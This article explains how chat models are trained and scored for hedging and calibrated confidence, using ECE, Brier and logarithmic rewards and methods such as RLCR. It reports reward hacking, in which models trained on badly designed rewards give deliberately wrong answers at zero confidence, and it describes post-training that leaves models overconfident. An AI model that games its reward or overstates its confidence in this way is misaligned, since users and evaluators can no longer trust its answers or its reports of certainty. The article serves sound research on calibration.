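# Training chat models to hedge and to be calibrated on contested questions

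## What do hedging and calibration mean, and what makes a question contested?

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a large language model that a developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. People ask chat models about nearly everything, including matters on which well-informed people disagree, and a false or one-sided answer can be as fluent as a sound one. Some developers therefore train their models to state how sure they are, present several sides of a disputed question and avoid inflaming the user.

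That description contains two aims. The first is confidence that matches accuracy. If a model says it is "90% sure" of many answers and about nine in ten are right, its confidence is well calibrated, and anyone with an answer key can check this. The second is balance on questions that have no agreed answer. Without an answer key, an evaluator can only look at how the model treats the competing views. The sentence "economists disagree about this" can serve either aim, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.

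### One question, several manners of answering

Take the question whether a national minimum wage of $20 an hour would cost jobs. The answers below are invented.

| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain assertion | It would cost jobs. |
| Verbalised confidence | It would cost jobs. I am 70% confident of that. |
| Hedge | It would probably cost some jobs, though perhaps not many. |
| Abstention | I don't know whether it would. |
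| Refusal | I don't discuss wage policy. |
| Balance | Some economists expect employers to cut staff or hours. Others expect better pay to reduce turnover and raise spending, which would offset part of the cost. |

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, as a number or in words. Checking whether a stated confidence of 70% is calibrated requires collecting many answers given at 70% and counting how many are correct.

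A hedge is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, such as "probably", a caveat or a counterargument. It applies to a particular claim, so one answer can state some claims firmly and hedge others. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give the example of an answer that states outright that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." They call an answer faithful if the firmness of each claim matches the model's internal confidence in it. Later sections call this property faithful calibration.

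Hedges are harder to score than numbers because readers interpret the same hedge differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, and trained a small model on the ratings to turn hedges into numbers. They concede that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence.

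Hedges also differ in whose uncertainty they describe. "I'm not entirely sure" is about the speaker, while "There's too much uncertainty to give a confident answer" is about the state of knowledge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the two kinds separately. The difference is large for a contested question, because the second kind implies that looking elsewhere will not settle it. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, the paper's list of personal hedges includes "The data on this topic is inconclusive," which describes the state of knowledge.

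Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is not known, while refusal means declining the topic or the task. Researchers do not always separate the two (Tao and colleagues use one category for both complete uncertainty and declining to reply), but developers treat them very differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts refusing a political question without a valid reason as a form of bias. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model to have, allows the model to refuse if it is open about doing so. The same document condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, which look like hedges but work like concealed refusals, and calls them "epistemic cowardice".

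An evaluator can judge balance, in the last row of the table, from one answer, but must compare two to judge even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes even-handedness as treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. To test it on the wage question, an evaluator would request one essay in favour of the $20 minimum and another against it, then compare them. Both essays could be entirely one-sided and unhedged and the model would still be even-handed, but it would not be if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

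Finally, a calm answer avoids escalation, meaning that it does not mirror and amplify an angry user's language. OpenAI wrote test questions on each topic in five political slants, so a neutral question about the role of the US border has a charged counterpart that begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." OpenAI still allows the model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, its coverage of the issue and its facts stay neutral.

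### Scoring stated confidence

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every *p* between 0 and 1, the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*.

Real data only approximate this, so researchers need a measure of the shortfall. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at 60%, and 24 of them are right. Accuracy in the first group is 45/60, or 75%, which is 15 percentage points below the stated confidence. In the second group it is 24/40, exactly the stated 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers:

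$$0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.09$$

With many different confidence levels, researchers first sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. For *n* answers in bins *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in a bin and "confidence" is their average stated confidence. Zero is the best value. A common variant squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which turns the 0.09 of the example into 0.116. The choice of bins also moves the figure, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable. And somebody has to decide what to do with abstentions. Tao and colleagues leave them out, which means that a model can abstain on the hard questions and have its ECE computed on the rest.

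The Brier score does without bins. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. In the example, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, while at 60% the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36:

$$\frac{45(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 24(0.16) + 16(0.36)}{100} = 0.222$$

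If the model had stated 75% for the first group, which was its true accuracy there, the score would have been 0.209. Overconfidence accounts for the difference between that and the actual score. The remaining error comes from the model's inability to distinguish the wrong answers in that group from the right ones.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Somebody who believes a claim with probability *q* but states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest only when *p* = *q*. This property makes proper scoring rules usable as rewards in training. ECE is not proper, because a model can get a perfect score without reporting how confident it is in each answer. The model in the example got 69 of 100 answers right, so if it had attached "69%" to every answer,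 its ECE would have been zero, but the user would have learned nothing about which answers to trust.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes this objection to using calibration as the main criterion. Part of the remedy is to also report discrimination, which is whether right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.58 in the example and 0.5, the level of chance, for the model that always states 69%.

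Their second objection, that a model's calibration depends on the questions it is tested on, matters more for contested questions. A model can have low calibration error on a mixed benchmark but large errors on any one topic in it, so good calibration on trivia doesn't guarantee good calibration on economics or medicine. Models can also be poorly calibrated on trivia. When Matta and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family state its confidence on 1,500 short factual questions, most of its answers came with near-certain confidence whether they were right or wrong, and its calibration error (in the squared variant) was 0.778.

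### Three kinds of contested question

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete, their values differ, or both. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Public disagreement alone does not make a question contested. Whether childhood vaccines cause autism is settled, because the evidence shows that they don't and experts largely agree, even though many people believe otherwise. A model that gave the two sides equal room would create a false balance.

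The minimum wage gives rise to all three kinds of contested question:

- Did past increases of this size reduce employment? This is an open empirical question. It has an answer, which researchers have not yet established to general satisfaction.
- If the government adopts a $20 minimum next year, will unemployment be higher two years later? This is a forecast. Nobody has the answer now, but it will arrive on a known date.
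- Is higher pay for many workers worth the loss of work for some? This is a dispute of values. Two people could agree on every figure and still answer it differently.

Both formulas above require knowing whether each answer was right. An evaluator can score a model's stated confidence in a forecast once the forecast's date arrives. For an open empirical question, the evaluator has to wait for evidence that settles it, which may take decades or never come. In the meantime, the evaluator has to test the model on questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over. For example, Lin and colleagues name economic forecasts and open problems in science and mathematics as cases where users would most need calibrated statements, but they test on arithmetic.

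There is nothing to enter in the formula for the dispute over values. Even if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers hold, scoring requires a procedure for finding them that the disputing parties would accept, and nobody has one. Evaluators could substitute the majority view of ethicists or of the public, but they would then be scoring the model's predictions of opinion, which is an empirical matter. If a model states that it is "60% confident" that the trade-off is worth it, no count of outcomes can show that 60% is too high or too low. Evaluators can instead score balance, using separate methods that a later section covers.

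Most political questions people ask are partly about facts and partly about values. When asked "Should we raise the minimum wage?", a model can state its confidence on the factual part, but it can only lay out the positions on the part about values. An answer that hedges both parts in the same way hides the difference from the user. *Claude's Constitution* asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is in tension with official scientific or government bodies. The developer or the model must therefore judge which questions are settled, and people will dispute some of those judgments.

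### How developers make a chat model

A chat model can learn to hedge at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes a large amount of text and learns to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example questions with the desired answers and adjusts it to make those answers more probable. If the answers contain hedges, the model learns to hedge.

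The third stage is learning from preferences. People, or another model following written criteria, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy from before this stage. Tao and colleagues chose not to use DPO to teach hedging because they wanted the model to express its internal uncertainty rather than adopt the uncertain tone that people prefer.

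The fourth stage is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, and a program rewards it when the result is correct. In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages. Anthropic uses its constitution at several of them, and Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data.

Training for calibration can use questions with checkable answers, because checking whether an answer is right can also show whether the model was too confident in it. Balance on questions of values can't be checked this way, so training for it depends on examples, preferences and written criteria, and therefore on the judgment of whoever supplies them.

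### The first work on stated confidence

Two papers from 2022 are the usual starting point. One of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), found that large pretrained models are well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, and that they can estimate with some success whether their own answers are correct. To be well calibrated, the model had to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing one of them with "none of the above" made calibration markedly worse. These tests measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to a token such as "(B)" or "True", and users of a chat product never see that probability.

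Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to state its confidence as part of its answer. The training labels were the model's actual success rates on each type of addition and subtraction problem. The stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on new types of question, though the evidence was uneven. On unfamiliar problems with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.34 for a constant guess taken from the training set. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153).

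Neither result means that a chat model will express uncertainty without being asked. In 2025 Tao and colleagues measured the hedging of commercial models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and found an ECE of 0.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.54 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Explicitly telling the models to hedge when uncertain lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4, at least, could therefore hedge much more accurately than it did by default.

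## Why does ordinary fine-tuning make chat models sound too sure?

Claude Sonnet 4 hedged much more accurately once Tao and colleagues told it to, so part of its default overconfidence must come from something other than an inability to recognize its own limits. The likely source is post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early sign of this. It compared the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options before and after reinforcement learning, and the model was well calibrated before but less so after. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two charts of these results.

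### Wrong answers cost nothing

Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if the guess is a random date for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

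"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, survive post-training because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but the grading criteria may still place "I don't know" below an answer containing fabrications. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models, which favours models that guess. The effect is more direct in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, because the score is the reward.

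OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. The company's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right should then answer if

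$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this threshold, which is a slip.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. With this penalty, the SimpleQA results above would come to −201 points per 100 questions for o4-mini and −56 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. That is only an illustration, since nobody had told either model about a penalty.

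Kalai and colleagues use "behavioural calibration" to describe a model that, for any stated threshold, answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Evaluators can check for this without asking the model for a probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the idea into a training reward, which the next section covers.

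In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of score affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. They asked four leading 2025 models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't.

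| Model | Accuracy, without and with safeguard | Score if each error costs 1 point, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

The safeguard cut the share of questions GPT-5 got wrong from about 44% to about 14%, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, the safeguard improved every model's score.

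The scores in the table come from prompts that didn't mention a scoring rule. In a further test, the prompts stated the rule, and without the safeguard all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. I think this result is more worrying, because it means changing the instructions does not by itself undo the overconfidence.

This explanation has two limits. First, users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper, and sorting answers into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for "I would guess". Second, the incentive is a better explanation of why a model guesses than of why the guess sounds certain, because a grader that only checks the answer gives the same point to "1961" and "probably 1961".

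### Raters and reward models mark hedges down

Preference training affects how chat models word their answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with responses phrased in 30 ways that language models commonly use. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's..." scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. A chat model trained to maximize these scores would learn to drop its hedges.

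They then looked for the bias in the preference datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters did not favor certainty itself. The differences are small, and they don't prove that raters rejected texts because of the hedges, since the hedged answers may also have been worse.

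Experiments that vary only the expression of confidence avoid this problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently favoured the higher score, whether the original dataset marked the answer as better or worse. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a sound reward model would rank answers in this order: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. All the reward models it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

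Zhou and colleagues also compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the model trained with RLHF did the reverse. These models are old, but the reward-model results from 2026 suggest that training still pushes models to sound sure.

A preference for plain statements is enough to make a model sound sure. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard trivia questions and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

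On contested questions, raters' bias against hedging probably matters more than right-or-wrong grading, because there is no answer key and developers depend on comparisons between answers. But we can't tell from a test on capital cities how strongly raters penalise hedging about the minimum wage, where they might welcome it.

### Comparing the training methods

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute the different effects of fine-tuning methods on a model's token probabilities to what each method optimises. Suppose that among questions a model cannot tell apart, the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. If the model is instead rewarded with 1 for a right answer and 0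 for a wrong one, answering A with probability *x* earns 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) on average. That is highest at *x* = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. According to Xie and colleagues, DPO has a similar effect because it widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers regardless of how often each is right.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with seven tasks that included trivia, school mathematics and news classification. Each method started from the same model and training data. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and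 used the probability of "Yes".

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO under a right-or-wrong reward, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. They trained on 500 examples each from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels prompts as safe or unsafe. For each task, they also tested the models on a similar dataset not used in training. The table gives expected calibration errors for the 4-billion-parameter models in both papers.

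| Test | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, average of seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 | not tested |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.067 | not tested |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.110 | not tested |
| XSTest (held out) | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.122 | not tested |

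Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest error in every row. GRPO and DPO also reduced the error, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Xie and colleagues' abstract that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to higher accuracy, which brings accuracy closer to the model's confidence, which stays near 100%. The AUROC results only partly support them. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 with supervised fine-tuning, barely changed with GRPO (0.809) and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

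Alibaba had already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair a model's confidence and that further reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. To show that reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident, researchers would need to start from a calibrated model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

The papers disagree about whether using supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO lowers accuracy. In Yaldiz and colleagues' tests, GRPO models were about 3 percentage points more accurate on average than supervised fine-tuned models, which gives developers a reason to accept GRPO's overconfidence. In Xie and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning was also more accurate, at 82.0% against 80.6%. One difference between the tests is that Yaldiz and colleagues trained the supervised models to answer immediately, while their GRPO models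 reasoned in writing first.

That written reasoning may explain much of the overconfidence they measured. When they sampled 64 answers per question from the starting models, at least 94% of the answers in every test gave the final choice a probability above 0.99. GRPO therefore had almost no answers with lower confidence to reinforce. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice, the model switched to that choice in at least 92% of cases, again with near certainty. The probability of the final token measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an option, and was little evidence of whether that option was right.

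### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence chat models state when asked can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. This is compatible with the GPT-4 result, because post-training could distort the probabilities of the answer tokens while leaving the model with some ability to estimate its own accuracy.

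Stated confidence can still be poorly calibrated, as later results show. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The models used emphatic phrases in 20% of their answers and hedges in 14%. Only 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy but greatly overstated it. The near-certain Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested is a more recent example.

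## How can a model be trained to state a calibrated confidence?

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model stated 55% confidence or 100%. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to state better numbers, but the developer must supply a target confidence for every training question, and nobody can observe a model's chance of being right on a single question. Lin and colleagues instead used the model's success rate on each type of arithmetic problem as the target. Reinforcement learning can work without these targets. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct.

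A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is the obvious candidate for the reward because it rewards honest confidence. But these rules come from forecasting, where the forecaster usually can't influence the event. A chat model chooses the answer it is rating, so it can also improve its score by giving a plainly wrong answer with near-zero confidence.

### Combining correctness with the Brier score

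Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* the confidence the model states, and *p* its actual chance of being right. With the Brier score as the only reward, the model receives −(*q* − *c*)². If it states *q* = *p*, its expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.24 at *p* = 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0, the highest possible score. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on this reward alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

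Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer now earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*². The expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form is largest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which earns *p*² on average. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27 and stating 1 earns 0.20. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0, but a real attempt that states *q* = *p* now earns more whenever *p* is above 0.

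This reward is closely related to the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Multiplying their scores by 1 − *t*, where *t* is the threshold, changes no decision, and then a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a mistake costs *t* and abstaining earns 0. Suppose an examiner draws *t* at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t*. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns

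$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

and a wrong one earns −*q*²/2. Both are exactly half of the RLCR reward, so RLCR amounts to training on every threshold at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also starts from the threshold idea.

### Why a logarithmic score can backfire

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so certainty in a wrong answer costs an infinite amount. If a developer adds it to the point for correctness, an honest model can expect

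$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.6 − 0.306 − 0.367, or about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 + ln 1 = 0, which is higher. The table compares an honest model's expected score under the two combined rewards.

| Chance of being right | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
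| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. Write the reward as λ*c* − *S*(*q*, *c*), where *S* is the penalty from a proper scoring rule and λ is the weight on correctness. A better answer never earns an honest model less than a worse one if and only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

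For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is never above 1, so a weight of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the left side is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite weight is enough.

The condition holds at *p* = 0.6, where the logarithmic expression is only −0.41, but it has to hold at every *p*, and with a weight of 1 it fails below about 0.27. This failure explains the example. As *p* rises from 0 to about 0.27, the expected reward drops from 0 to −0.31, and it doesn't return to 0 until *p* reaches about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a lower chance than that of being correct would do better to be wrong on purpose. A larger weight shrinks this range without eliminating it. With a weight of 5, deliberate errors earn more only when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

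To see whether models exploit this, Damani and colleagues built a task in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next draw. The prompt also let the model answer −1, which is never right, with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic version on 10,000 examples, the model answered −1 nearly every time and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, it made real predictions, got 34.4% of them right, and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

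The collapse did not happen on the ordinary questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. There, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues think the data and model size determine whether the problem appears. The toy task's prompt also described the escape route, which may have helped the model find it. The logarithmic score is therefore a risk in this combination, though models don't always exploit it.

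### What RLCR achieved on its own tasks

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with GRPO. In each response, the model reasoned, gave its answer, analyzed what might be wrong with that answer and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

One RLCR model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to account for missing information. Another was trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. The table compares RLCR with the untrained base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward.

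| Test | Measure | Base model | Ordinary RL | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, both needed paragraphs present | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed as in training | Accuracy | 30.4% | 46.0% | 44.4% |
| | ECE | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Big-Math | Accuracy | 48.1% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| | ECE | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning to within the margin of error and had a lower calibration error (0.03 compared with 0.37). The base model's calibration error was higher than both. As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error on the task it was trained on by raising accuracy. The model trained this way kept stating close to 100% confidence, so its calibration error was simply its error rate.

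A low ECE does not show that RLCR's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Attaching 62.1%, the model's accuracy, to every HotpotQA answer would give a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, which is only slightly better. It did better on the version with missing paragraphs, scoring 0.19 where a constant guess would score 0.247. That fits the design of the data, since missing paragraphs give the model a concrete reason to be unsure.

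Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A developer could also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its answers are right. On HotpotQA this came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, compared with RLCR's AUROC of 0.69. However, it requires running two large models.

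The results varied more on other base models. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.79 to 0.09 and raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.3%. For the newer Qwen3-8B, accuracy started at 61.1% and hardly changed, while the ECE fell only from 0.34 to 0.23. Developers who start from models that already answer well will probably get results closer to those for Qwen3-8B.

### Rewarding only the confidence

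Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score with no point for correctness at all. To see that the score is proper, take the expected reward *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) and set its derivative with respect to *q* to zero:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = p$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. In the experiments, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers keep the probability between 0.001 and 0.999. The penalty for a wrong answer, before rescaling, is then about 6.9 at a confidence of 10 and 2.3 at a confidence of 9. A model that maximises this reward should therefore state 10 only when it is more than about 98% sure.

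If the reward applied to the whole response, the incentive to be wrong on purpose would be even stronger than before, since an honest answer at *p* = 0.6 would earn −0.67. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by splitting each response into two steps. The model first answers the question. The training procedure then treats that answer as fixed input and rewards only the confidence tokens, so the model can't improve its reward by choosing a worse answer. The drawback is that this training doesn't improve the answers.

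The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on the question-and-answer pairs of TriviaQA. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, while the ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. Before training, the model mostly stated confidences of 8 or more. Afterwards it used more of the scale, and the higher AUROC means that it gave low numbers mostly to wrong answers.

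On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model attaches a confidence to each one it lists, the ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 (another table in the paper gives 0.106). Accuracy was 25.5% before training and 24.8% after. The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but less evenly. After training, the ECE was 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.092 for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and between 0.13 and 0.15 for two Qwen2.5 models.

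Users could get some of this benefit without training. The researchers had the untrained Llama model answer each question ten times and used the agreement between its answers as its confidence, which gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. This takes about ten times as much computation per question, whereas the trained model only has to write one more number.

Damani and colleagues object that methods which optimise only for calibration can lower accuracy, because a model may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. This happened to their own collapsed model and is a risk when the reward applies to the whole response, but fixing the answer first removes the incentive. When they tested a similar restriction, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, this is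 only weak evidence about Rewarding Doubt itself, because they used the Brier score and started from a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made almost uniformly certain.

### Using the spread of a model's answers as a target

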